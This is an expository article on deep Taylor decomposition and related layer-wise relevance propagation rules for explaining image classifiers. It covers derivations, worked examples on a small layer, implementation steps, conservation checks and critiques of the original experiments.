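# Deep Taylor decomposition and relative attributing propagation (RAP) for explaining image classifiers

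## What relevance propagation computes

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) and relative attributing propagation (RAP) explain the decisions of image classifiers. The classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and computes a class score, or logit, for each class it can recognise, such as "cat" or "dog". A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. DTD and RAP start from the score of a single class and work backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of that score, called its relevance. A relevance map shows the relevance of all the pixels as an image.

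Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family to which both methods belong. DTD began as an attempt to give LRP a theoretical basis. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, used Taylor expansions to derive rules for passing relevance backwards, and these closely resembled existing LRP rules with particular parameter settings. RAP is a later variant, introduced by Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, that keeps the backward pass but changes what positive and negative relevance mean. Since DTD differs from LRP mainly in its derivation and RAP mainly in how it interprets relevance, both use largely the same procedure, which is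 a reason to check whether they share LRP's known faults.

### From a class score back to the pixels

A neuron in one layer takes the activations x_i of the neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight w_ij that training has fixed, adds the products together with a constant b_j (the bias), and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols:

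z_ij = x_i w_ij

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

x_j = max(0, z_j)

The product z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and every rule below uses it. Since ReLU activations are never negative, the sign of a contribution inside the network is the sign of the weight. Convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, compute the same kind of sum over small patches of the image. The penultimate layer is the last one before the class scores. Each class has its own weights on the penultimate activations, and its score is the weighted sum of those activations.

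The backward pass begins after the forward pass has computed all these numbers. The user picks a class, not necessarily the one with the highest score, and gives its output neuron a relevance equal to its score and every other class zero. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend other starting points for examining a wrong prediction or what the network found in favour of an alternative. Some implementations start from 1 instead of the score, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) does. For the LRP rules in this section, this only rescales the map, because each rule is linear in the relevance coming from above.

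A propagation rule then splits the relevance R_j of each neuron into messages to the neurons that fed it. The relevance R_i of a lower neuron is the sum of the messages it receives. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in a patch, pass all their relevance to the neuron with that activation. At the input, summing relevance over the colour channels gives one number per pixel. The procedure takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass through the network, so explaining a second class adds little computation.

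Bach and colleagues built the method around conservation, the constraint that total relevance should be the same in every layer and equal the score being explained. If the "cat" score is 5, the pixels' relevances should add up to 5. This lets us read each pixel's relevance as a share of the score, but it is a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues give two maps that satisfy it. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other puts the entire score on the first pixel. Both maps depend on the picture only through the total score, and explaining a different class would change only their brightness. A relevance map's usefulness therefore has to come from the propagation rule.

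### LRP-0 and the gradient

The simplest rule, now usually known as LRP-0, shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

For example, suppose four neurons with activations (3, 1, 1, 1) feed two neurons without biases, A with weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and B with weights (1, 1, −1, 0). The contributions to A are (3, −1, 0, 0), which sum to 2, and those to B are (3, 1, −1, 0), which sum to 3. If the class score is the sum of their activations, 5, then A has relevance 2 and B has relevance 3.

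Because each upper neuron's relevance equals its activation here, the relevance LRP-0 passes down is the same as the original contributions. A sends (3, −1, 0, 0), B sends (3, 1, −1, 0), and the total is (6, 0, −1, 0), which sums to 5. The third neuron's relevance is negative because it lowered B's activation. The fourth gets zero because it has no connection to the layer above, while the second gets zero because it lowered A's activation and raised B's by the same amount. A zero in a map can therefore mean either that a neuron wasn't used or that its effects cancelled. Nam and colleagues regard this cancellation as a defect, since a neuron can strongly affect the layer above and still receive almost no relevance.

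A quicker way to get (6, 0, −1, 0) is to multiply each of the four activations by the gradient of the score with respect to it, which is how much the score changes per unit change in that activation. Here the four gradients are (2, 0, −1, 0), the sum of the two weight vectors. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed more generally that LRP reduces to gradient times input when activations are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the biases, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved the result by induction from the top layer down.

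Suppose that in some layer each neuron's relevance equals its activation times the gradient of the score with respect to it, R_j = x_j g_j. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the gradient is 1. For an active ReLU neuron, x_j = z_j, so the message to neuron i is (x_i w_ij / z_j) · z_j g_j = x_i w_ij g_j. By the chain rule, summing these messages over j gives x_i times its gradient, so the property also holds one layer down. An inactive neuron has zero activation and zero gradient, so it contributes nothing to either calculation. More generally, LRP-0 is backpropagation with the derivative of each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input, and both equal 1 for an active ReLU.

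Published versions of the formula treat biases differently. Samek and colleagues include the bias in the denominator z_j, and Nam and colleagues leave it out. If neuron B has a bias of 1, its activation and relevance rise to 4. With the bias in the denominator, B still sends down (3, 1, −1, 0), which matches gradient times input but adds up to only 3, because the bias absorbs the remaining 1. With the bias left out, B sends (4, 1.33, −1.33, 0), which keeps the total at 4 but no longer matches gradient times input. A ReLU network without biases has both properties, but in an ordinary network with biases, a user gets either the match with gradient times input or strict conservation.

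The equivalence makes LRP-0 easy to understand but also gives it the gradient's problems. In deep networks, the gradient can change erratically between neighbouring inputs (known as "shattered gradients"), which makes the map noisy. Samek and colleagues suggest reserving LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a classifier.

### Two ways to tame the rule

LRP-0 also has a numerical problem. If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the messages can become arbitrarily large in both directions. LRP-ε adds a small stabiliser ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

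R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

Adding ε reduces the total relevance passed on. With ε = 1, which is deliberately large for the small layer, A passes on two thirds of its 2 units and B three quarters of its 3, so about 3.58 of the original 5 units arrive. Neurons with weak net input lose the largest fraction.

The other remedy in the 2015 paper, LRP-αβ, never lets positive and negative contributions meet in one denominator. Write z_ij⁺ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_ij⁻ for a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Then:

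R_i = Σ_j ( α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻ ) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Each upper neuron now distributes α times its relevance among its positive contributors and −β times its relevance among its negative ones. (Bach and colleagues wrote the condition as α + β = 1 with a negative β, so their "α = 2, β = −1" is today's α = 2, β = 1.) Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a current software package, gives α = 2, β = 1 as the default. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative part. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out that this special case is the z⁺-rule, which DTD derives in a different way.

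In the small layer with α = 2 and β = 1, neuron A passes 4 units of relevance to its only positive contributor and −2 to its only negative one. Neuron B passes 6 units to its two positive contributors, split 3 to 1 into 4.5 and 1.5, and −3 to the third neuron.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Contribution to A | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
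| Contribution to B | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Relevance, LRP-0 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Relevance, LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 8.5 | −0.5 | −3 | 0 | 5 |

Both rows of relevance add up to 5, but they differ in ways that matter when someone reads a map. The third neuron lowered B's activation by 1, but LRP-αβ assigns it a relevance of −3 from B because β fixes the total negative relevance passed back from a neuron, however small the negative contributions were. If the third neuron's weight on B shrinks from −1 to −0.01, B's activation and relevance become 3.99. The third neuron then contributes only −0.01, but it receives −3.99 because it is the only negative contributor.

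If the weight is zero, relevance is no longer conserved. B then has relevance 4 and no negative contributions, so the rule gives 8 units to the positive contributors with no −4 to balance them. The condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only for neurons that have both positive and negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, any neuron without negative contributions passes twice its relevance to the layer below. Setting β = 0 avoids this problem.

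Bach and colleagues compared the rules on photographs, using a ready-made network for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 gave the finest-grained maps and the most negative relevance. With ε = 100, the maps were coarser and had less negative relevance. They attribute this to neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, because these neurons produce much of the negative relevance and a large ε suppresses them. They checked this explanation on a small number of images and present it as a qualitative argument. Still, it is a reason not to read too much into the amount of negative relevance in a map, since the user can change it by changing ε, without changing the network or the picture. Montavon and colleagues object more broadly that the choice among LRP's rules was mainly heuristic, a gap they intended DTD to fill.

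### What a user needs from a map

A relevance map should highlight the pixels the network used, which may not be the pixels of the object. In the ImageNet experiments, a tabby cat's fur received high relevance, and so did the road under the cat, which had a similar colour and texture. Blue sky can also be real evidence for an aeroplane. Bach and colleagues therefore tested their maps by changing pixels rather than by measuring overlap with object outlines. On handwritten digits, they inverted pixels in order of relevance. The true class's score collapsed quickly when they inverted the highest-scoring pixels first, but hardly changed when they inverted pixels with relevance near zero.

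Bach and colleagues define LRP so that positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. They tested the negative half by taking images of a 3, computing the map for the class "8", and inverting the pixels with the most negative relevance, which supposedly kept the digit from being an 8. At intermediate amounts of inversion, the network classified the images as 8s. The same procedure on images of a 4 with "9" as the target produced something like a noisy blob on a stick, and only a moderate rise in the score for 9. Negative relevance therefore carried usable information about the wrong class, more clearly for 3 and 8 than for 4 and 9.

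This reading of the signs does not apply to the two newer methods. For deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues require maps with no negative values, which amounts to assuming that the image contains no evidence against the class. In a RAP map, negative relevance marks the pixels with the least influence, so a blue background mattered little and is not evidence against the class.

A relevance map must also be specific to the class it explains. If a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the network gives both classes a high score, the map for "cat" should favour the left side and the map for "dog" the right. A method that returns nearly the same map for both is class-insensitive. This failure is easy to miss because people usually look only at the map for the predicted class. A class-insensitive map for "cat" may clearly highlight both animals, or only the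 cat, and look like a good explanation until it is compared with the nearly identical map for "dog".

Some overlap between maps is legitimate. Cats and dogs both have fur, and a network may use the same fur detectors for both. LRP is also narrower than users may expect because it considers only the target class, as *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) notes. The dog score plays no part in the cat map, so the fur counts in full for each class even though it does not help tell them apart. But *What is relevant in a text document?* says that LRP redistributes the score of each possible target class separately, and a method whose map stays the same when the target changes does not do that.

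The 2015 experiments show that class-specific maps are possible, at least in an easy case. Bach and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on handwritten digits and applied LRP-0 for different classes to the same image. For a handwritten 4, the blank gap at the top was strong positive evidence for "4" and negative evidence for "9", since a 9 would have a stroke closing the loop. Blank pixels could carry relevance only because the researchers coded white as −1, as LRP-0 always gives zero relevance to a pixel with value 0. In a smaller network, the lower part of a handwritten 2 got high positive relevance for both "2" and "6". The two maps differed in the upper arc, which counted heavily against "6" and pulled its score below zero. Without the negative relevance, the maps would have looked much more alike.

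## How to compute a deep Taylor map

Deep Taylor decomposition derives its propagation rules from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point. The approximation takes the function's value at that point and adds, for each input, the slope multiplied by how far the input has moved. Montavon and colleagues begin by expanding the whole classifier. Let f(x) be the class score of an image x, and let x̃ be a root point, meaning an image for which f(x̃) = 0. Then:

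f(x) = Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p) + ε

Each term in the sum belongs to one pixel p and becomes that pixel's relevance. The relevance is large if the score is sensitive to the pixel and the pixel differs a lot from its value in the root. The remainder ε holds the second-order and higher terms. Most of these involve several pixels at once, so there is no obvious way to divide them among the pixels, and the method drops them.

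The map depends on the choice of root. Montavon and colleagues imagine a photograph of a building, with the root being the same photograph with the building blurred. Subtracting the root from the photograph leaves only the building, so the surrounding trees and sky get no relevance. A good root therefore removes whatever the class score responded to and changes as little else as possible, which suggests using the root nearest to the image.

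### The trouble with expanding the whole network

Finding the nearest root means minimising the distance to the image while holding the score at zero. This takes an iterative search that evaluates the network at every step, and the search can fail because the problem is not convex. Even a successful search may be useless, because the nearest root of a large network often looks identical to the original image, as Montavon and colleagues note in the 2017 journal version. The difference between the two is then faint noise in which no building is visible.

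The dropped remainder causes a separate problem. For example, suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input is (2, 3), where f is 6. At the root (0, 3), the slopes are 3 and 0, so the first input gets all 6 units. At the root (2, 0), the slopes are 0 and 2, so the second input gets all 6. At the root (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so neither input gets anything and all 6 units fall in the dropped remainder ε. The same score therefore has three different explanations, depending on the root.

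DTD's answer is to make many small expansions instead of one big one. When the backward pass reaches neuron j, which already has relevance R_j, DTD treats R_j as a function of the activations x_i in the layer below. It expands that function around a root of its own, x̃⁽ʲ⁾, and the terms of the expansion are the messages to the lower neurons:

R_ij = (∂R_j/∂x_i at x̃⁽ʲ⁾) · (x_i − x̃_i⁽ʲ⁾)

As in LRP, the relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages it receives. A single neuron is simple enough that a formula gives its root without a search.

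### Deriving the rules for one layer

Montavon and colleagues derive this for a ReLU layer followed by sum-pooling, where the score is the sum of the layer's activations. The small layer from the previous section has this form, with inputs (3, 1, 1, 1) and weights (1, −1, 0, 0) for neuron A and (1, 1, −1, 0) for neuron B. The derivation also requires every bias to be zero or negative.

The computation starts at the output, where the score is Σ_j x_j. A root must make this sum zero. Because ReLU activations cannot be negative, the only root has every x_j at zero. The slope with respect to each x_j is 1, so the first step gives R_j = x_j, which assigns relevance 2 to A and 3 to B.

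The next step has more freedom. The relevance of neuron j is now

R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

and the roots of interest lie where the expression inside the brackets reaches zero. With four inputs, that is a whole three-dimensional surface of points. DTD picks one by starting at the actual input and moving in a straight line along a search direction v until the neuron reaches zero:

x̃_i = x_i − t · v_i, with t = R_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij

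Along this line the neuron's output is linear and its slope with respect to input i is w_ij. Multiplying the slope by the distance moved, t · v_i, gives the general rule:

R_ij = (v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj) · R_j

If the neuron is inactive, its input is already a root and it passes no relevance down. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the expansion would work at any point on the neuron's active side. Expanding at a root, where the neuron's output is zero, leaves no relevance in the constant term. They also note that a ReLU has no slope exactly at zero, so DTD uses the slope from the active side.

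The fractions in the general rule add up to 1 for any direction v that reaches a root, so conservation barely limits the choice of v. Positivity, which requires that no relevance be negative, limits it more, because v_i and w_ij must never have opposite signs. Montavon and colleagues call a map consistent if it is both conservative and positive, and they choose v according to the values that the inputs can take.

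**Any real input: the w²-rule.** If the inputs have no restrictions, DTD uses the nearest root. The shortest way there follows the weights, so v_i = w_ij and

R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj²) · R_j

For A, the nearest root is (2, 2, 1, 1). The path lowers the first input by 1 and raises the second by 1, and each change accounts for 1 of A's 2 units. For B, the root is (2, 0, 2, 1), and the first three inputs get 1 unit each.

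This root can be an impossible input. For example, if the second input were 0.5 instead of 1, its value at B's nearest root would be about −0.33, which no ReLU neuron can output.

**Non-negative inputs: the z⁺-rule.** For layers that take their input from ReLUs, DTD leaves inputs with negative weights alone and shrinks those with positive weights towards zero, all by the same factor. The direction is v_i = x_i where w_ij is positive and v_i = 0 elsewhere. With w_ij⁺ for the positive part of a weight, this gives

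R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_k x_k w_kj⁺) · R_j

A root always exists on this path because, at its far end, every exciting input is zero and only negative contributions and a non-positive bias remain. In the small layer, A's root is (1, 1, 1, 1), and all its relevance goes to the first input. B's root is (0.75, 0.25, 1, 1), and its relevance splits into 2.25 and 0.75. The resulting formula is the same as LRP-αβ with β = 0.

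**Pixels within bounds: the zᴮ-rule.** Pixels have a smallest value l_i and a largest value h_i, with l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i in the units that the network receives. DTD now moves towards the worst possible image for the neuron, in which every pixel with a positive weight is at its minimum and every pixel with a negative weight is at its maximum. If w_ij⁻ is the negative part of a weight, pixel i's share of R_j is proportional to

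q_ij = x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻ = (x_i − l_i) w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i) w_ij⁻

The right-hand form shows that the result is never negative, because its first product multiplies two non-negative numbers and its second multiplies two non-positive ones. It also shows that a pixel is credited for its distance from the value that would have lowered the neuron's activation most.

For example, suppose the small layer's four inputs are pixels with values between 0 and 4. The table compares the result with those of the other rules, including LRP-0, which follows from the same formula if the search moves directly toward the origin.

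| Rule | Inputs it assumes | Search direction v_i | Relevance in the small layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | any | x_i | (6, 0, −1, 0) |
| w² | any real number | w_ij | (2, 2, 1, 0) |
| z⁺ | zero or positive | x_i if w_ij > 0, otherwise 0 | (4.25, 0.75, 0, 0) |
| zᴮ | between 0 and 4 | distance from the worst bound | (2.29, 1.43, 1.29, 0) |

All four results add up to 5. The w²-rule and z⁺-rule give different results because they use the activations differently. The w²-rule ignores them when splitting a neuron's relevance, so the first two inputs get 2 units each although one activation is three times the other. The image still affects the result through R_j. The w²-rule also gives one positive unit to the third input, which lowered B's activation, because raising that input further is part of the shortest way to bring B's activation to zero. The z⁺-rule can only lower inputs with positive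 weights, so it gives the third input nothing and concentrates relevance on the first, which was active and had a positive weight.

In the zᴮ row the third input gets even more relevance, 1.29. Its value is 1 on a scale that goes up to 4, so it lowered B much less than it could have. Giving an input relevance for this makes some sense for pixels, since a dark patch can be evidence for a shape, but it would be odd for hidden neurons.

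*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) argues for choosing the direction from a model of how signal and noise combine in the data, rather than from the inputs' range. Selection by input range is still in use, though. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same general formula, with shares that depend on the input domain, to map what image-based agents respond to. Researchers also still use the framework to introduce LRP for newer architectures, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) does for transformers.

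### From one layer to a deep network

The derivation worked because the relevance of A and B equalled their activations, which were a known function of the inputs. In a deep network, the relevance of a hidden neuron also depends on everything above it. The same edge detector may matter a great deal when it responds to a cat's ear but not at all when it responds to a curtain. To expand a neuron's relevance in terms of the layer below, DTD needs a formula that predicts the relevance from that layer. Montavon and colleagues call this formula a relevance model and propose two.

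The min-max model learns the formula from data. For a pooled neuron k with relevance R_k, it fits a small network of the kind just analysed:

R̂_k = Σ_j y_j, with y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i u_ij + a_j)

a_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l u_lj + d_j)

Here R_l are relevances from the layer above, and training sets the weights u and the constants d_j to minimise the average squared difference between R̂_k and the true R_k. The term a_j acts as a bias that depends on context. It can switch y_j off if the detected feature is not relevant to the layers above, and since it is never positive, the model satisfies the condition on biases. Each y_j then replaces R_j, and the w²-, z⁺- or zᴮ-rule distributes it using the learned weights. Conservation holds only as well as the model fits, and the user has to train extra models before producing any explanations.

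The training-free model replaces the learning with an approximation. It assumes that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive factor that barely changes, R_j = x_j d_j. At the top this is exact, because the output's relevance is its score and the factor is 1. If the factor is constant, then R_j is itself a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights and bias:

R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i (w_ij d_j) + b_j d_j)

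*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial on explanation methods, calls this a "relevance neuron". The earlier derivation applies to it unchanged. The factor d_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share, so it cancels and the z⁺-rule keeps its form. The relevance one layer down is then

R_i = x_i · d_i, with d_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ R_j / Σ_k x_k w_kj⁺

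This is again an activation times a positive factor, so the same argument can be repeated down to the pixels. Every layer except the lowest has to use the z⁺-rule to preserve this form. The w²-rule, for instance, produces a relevance that does not contain x_i as a factor, so the argument could not be repeated at the next layer. The lowest layer does not need to preserve the form, so it can use either the w²-rule or the zᴮ-rule.

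The factor is only approximately constant. In the small layer, the first input has activation 3 and relevance 4.25, so its factor is 1.42. If its activation rises to 4, its relevance becomes 6.2 and its factor 1.55, so a 33% increase in activation raises the factor by 9%. In a wide layer, each activation is a smaller part of the sums in d_i, and Montavon and colleagues expect its effect on the factor to be very limited. Pooling adds another factor, the ratio between the pooled value and the sum of the activations in the pool. This ratio stays the same if all the activations in a pool grow by the same proportion or swap places. These arguments make a nearly constant factor plausible but don't bound how much it can vary, and Sixt and Landgraf dispute them.

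### The procedure for a convolutional network

The training-free version is what people normally mean by a deep Taylor map. Computing one takes the following steps.

1. Run the image through the network, store the activations, and start from the score of the chosen class, as in LRP.
2. Apply the z⁺-rule to every fully connected and convolutional layer except the lowest, working downwards.
3. In each pooling layer, divide a pooled neuron's relevance in proportion to the activations in its pool.
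4. Skip the normalisation layers, handing their relevance down unchanged.
5. Apply the zᴮ-rule to the lowest convolutional layer, then sum over the colour channels.

The z⁺ step needs no special code for convolutions, because deep learning libraries already contain the forward and backward operations it uses. The tutorial makes a copy of the layer with all negative weights set to zero, runs the stored activations forward through the copy, divides the relevance from above by the result, and runs the quotients backward through the copy. Multiplying the result by the stored activations gives the relevance of the layer below. The zᴮ-rule works the same way with three copies of the layer. The copy with the original weights takes the image as input, the copy with only the positive weights takes the lower bounds l_i, and the copy with only the negative weights takes the upper bounds h_i. The bounds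 have to match any preprocessing. If the software subtracts an average colour from each pixel, it must also subtract it from l_i and h_i.

Ready-made networks also break the condition on biases. Suppose B had a bias of 2, which would raise its activation to 5. Setting its exciting inputs to zero would still leave −1 + 2 = 1, so the z⁺ path would contain no root. Montavon and colleagues therefore treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, which adds max(0, b_j) to the denominator. B's 5 units then split in the ratio 3 : 1 : 2, so the first two inputs get 2.5 and 0.83, and the bias gets 1.67. The tutorial's sample code instead sets the bias to zero in the copied layer, so all 5 units go to the real inputs. The two versions can give different maps for the same network, so it helps to know which one a software package uses.

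Practice also varies for layers without weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still gives all of a max-pooling layer's relevance to the strongest neuron, as Bach and colleagues did. The tutorial recommends sharing it proportionally because the map then changes smoothly when two activations in a pool are nearly tied. Skipping normalisation layers suited the networks of 2015, but *Hidden Monotonicity* describes merging them into the neighbouring linear or convolutional layers as common practice. Merging changes the weights and biases used in the z⁺-rule, so it has to come before the backward pass.

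If the user can still choose the network, the tutorial recommends forcing biases to be zero or negative during training, using sum- or average-pooling, and keeping the number of fully connected layers low, since LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in those layers.

### Two checks on the result

The derivation guarantees that total relevance is conserved and that no relevance value is negative, and both properties are easy to test. Adding up the relevance at each layer, including whatever the biases have absorbed, and comparing each sum with the class score tests conservation and shows where relevance is lost.

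If the pixel relevances sum to less than the output score, biases and stabilising terms have often absorbed the difference, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes. If the missing amount matches the relevance assigned to the biases, the code is working correctly. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) suggests training with zero biases if exact conservation matters.

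Other mismatches point to real problems. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes one in a network with a single input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25. The output is 0.75, so with α = 1 the input should get 0.75. The innsight package returned this value, but version 2.0.2 of the innvestigate package returned 1. Checking the sum exposes this error, which would not be visible in a picture of the map. The paper suggests that innvestigate had probably included the negative bias among the positive contributions, which would make the denominator 0.75 instead of 1 and inflate the result.

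A mismatch can also mean that the rule does not suit the network. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, checked conservation on two image classifiers. Conservation held to within rounding error on VGG-16, a ReLU network, but the z⁺-rule lost part of the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose hidden values can be negative. The z⁺-rule's derivation assumes non-negative inputs, so this failure calls for a different rule rather than a bug fix.

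A negative value in the map has only a few possible causes. The class score may have been negative, which reverses the sign of the whole map. Some pixels may lie outside the bounds given to the zᴮ-rule, usually because of preprocessing. Or a layer may be using signed contributions or receiving negative activations, neither of which the z⁺-rule allows.

Passing both checks is little evidence that a map is good, since a map that spreads the score evenly over all pixels also passes them. A more demanding test of the code is to compare its relevances with those computed from explicit root points. Sixt and Landgraf did this for a small random network, and their relevances matched those from Captum, a widely used software package, to within 10⁻⁸.

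### The original experiments

Montavon and colleagues first tried the method on a task they designed to fit its assumptions. They placed two handwritten MNIST digits side by side in a 28 × 56 pixel image. One was a distractor from 4 to 9. The network had to output 100 if the other digit was from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. The network had one layer of 400 hidden neurons, sum-pooling, and biases that were kept at or below zero during training.

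"Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" compares the w²- and zᴮ-rules with two older methods. Sensitivity analysis, which uses the squared gradient, gave incomplete maps and put considerable relevance on the empty border of the image. The nearest-root expansion of the whole network picked out the digit but lost a large part of the relevance. Its search stopped once the score had fallen below a tenth of its original value, so it did not reach a true root. Both deep Taylor rules conserved the total relevance and gave no negative values. The w² maps were blurred and did not line up well with the strokes, as one might expect from a rule that ignores pixel values when it splits a neuron's relevance. The zᴮ maps were also blurred but covered the digit properly.

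A deeper version pooled the 400 neurons into 100 units and added a second layer of 400. The training-free maps conserved relevance fully, and the min-max maps nearly did. Montavon and colleagues judged the two similar in quality and took this as a sign that the constant-factor approximation works in practice. This result is encouraging, but the network had only two ReLU layers, and they judged quality by looking at maps for a dozen images. The conservation and positivity results are weaker evidence than they seem, because both properties follow from the algebra. A plot confirming them shows that the code is correct and that the older methods lack these properties, but not that the relevance is on the right pixels.

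For photographs, the researchers used unmodified CaffeNet and GoogLeNet networks trained on ImageNet. They judged the maps by eye and reported no measurements of their own. The maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and both frogs in a picture of two, but not the horizontal lines above the cat. The map was more diffuse for a flock of overlapping sheep against a background of similar colour. GoogLeNet's maps had better spatial resolution than CaffeNet's, which the researchers connected with GoogLeNet's higher accuracy.

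Their supplement compares DTD with the older LRP rules. LRP needed different parameters for different networks. With α = 2 and β = 1 it worked well on CaffeNet, but its maps were too sparse on GoogLeNet and contained a lot of negative relevance on the digits. DTD gave similar-looking maps across networks without tuning. But LRP's maps were sharper, tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and showed less of the grid pattern that appears when the lowest layer moves its filters several pixels at a time. The researchers could not explain these advantages and left them for future work.

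None of these experiments compared maps for different classes. The digit network had only one output, and each photograph had a map for only one class, so the results cannot rule out that the maps are insensitive to the class being explained.

### What positivity assumes

DTD's positive maps look cleaner than LRP's, but DTD assumes that no pixel is evidence against the class. Montavon and colleagues think of the score f as the amount of an object that the network has detected. If there is none, f is zero and a consistent map has to be blank.

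This fits a detector whose output could never fall below zero, like the one for digit pairs, better than it fits an ordinary classifier. If the evidence for and against "6" in Bach and colleagues' handwritten 2 had cancelled exactly, the score for "6" would have been zero and a deep Taylor map would have been empty, despite plenty of evidence on both sides.

The z⁺-rule hides this kind of evidence even when the score is positive. In the small layer, it gives zero relevance to both the third input, which lowered B, and the unconnected fourth, so the two look the same in the map.

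The tutorial recommends the deep Taylor rules by default. For uncertain predictions, where some of the input may contradict the class, it recommends replacing the z⁺-rule in the hidden layers with LRP-αβ at α = 2 and β = 1. This brings negative relevance back into the map, which loses the guarantee of positivity that motivated the z⁺-rule.

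## What the Taylor argument justifies when choosing a rule

DTD's general rule leaves the search direction v open. Different directions produce the z⁺-rule and the w²-rule, and also most of the LRP rules that people choose between in practice. One of these is newer than DTD. Montavon and several co-authors introduced LRP-γ in a 2019 overview of LRP. It keeps the negative contributions but gives extra weight to the positive ones:

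R_i = Σ_j ( x_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k x_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺) ) · R_j

The user sets γ to zero or any positive number. In the small layer, γ = 0 gives the LRP-0 result, (6, 0, −1, 0). Raising γ to 1 gives (4.97, 0.46, −0.43, 0), and γ = 10 gives (4.36, 0.70, −0.07, 0), which is close to the z⁺ result of (4.25, 0.75, 0, 0). Increasing γ therefore moves LRP-γ from one older rule, LRP-0, toward the other, z⁺.

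The table assumes that the layer has no biases and that the relevance arriving from above is positive.

| Rule | Search direction v_i | Inputs it suits | Possible signs | Limiting cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | x_i, which leads to the origin | any | both | none |
| LRP-ε | x_i, but stops before the root | any | both | ε → 0 gives LRP-0 |
| LRP-γ | (1 + γ) x_i if w_ij > 0, otherwise x_i | zero or positive | both | γ = 0 gives LRP-0, γ → ∞ gives z⁺ |
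| z⁺ | x_i if w_ij > 0, otherwise 0 | zero or positive | positive only | the end point of LRP-γ |
| w² | w_ij, which leads to the nearest root | any real number | positive only | none |

LRP-ε fits the scheme least well because it expands around a point that is not a root. This point lies on the same line as the one for LRP-0, but at x · ε / (z_j + ε). With ε = 1, the point for neuron A is a third of its original input. The output there is 2/3 rather than zero, which is exactly the amount of relevance that the stabiliser absorbs.

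Montavon and colleagues choose a direction based on the values a layer's inputs can take. This excludes some options but leaves more than one. For a layer with non-negative inputs, LRP-0, z⁺ and LRP-γ with any γ are all still allowed, and their maps differ in sign as well as magnitude. If the activations have a known maximum, requiring positive maps still leaves a choice between z⁺ and zᴮ.

Sixt and Landgraf conclude that DTD offers no principled way to pick a root. They contrast it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Four axioms allow only one such division, and DTD has no comparable set. The 2019 overview added other criteria, such as how much a rule spreads relevance out, and advised users to ask people which kind of explanation they find easiest to understand. This is reasonable advice about presentation, but it doesn't follow from Taylor's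 theorem.

Montavon and colleagues wrote that nobody can list every property a meaningful map should have, and that the missing ones have to come implicitly from the choice of algorithm. The derivation therefore matters a great deal, because it has to determine whatever conservation and positivity leave unsettled.

### Why the root must share the input's region

A ReLU network computes a piecewise-linear function. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the score changes linearly with the input, so its gradient stays the same. A linear region is a connected set of inputs with the same gradient. Crossing into another region can change the gradient by any amount.

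In a ReLU network, a first-order Taylor expansion is exact if the root and the input share a linear region, because the gradient is constant between them. If they lie in different regions, nothing bounds the error.

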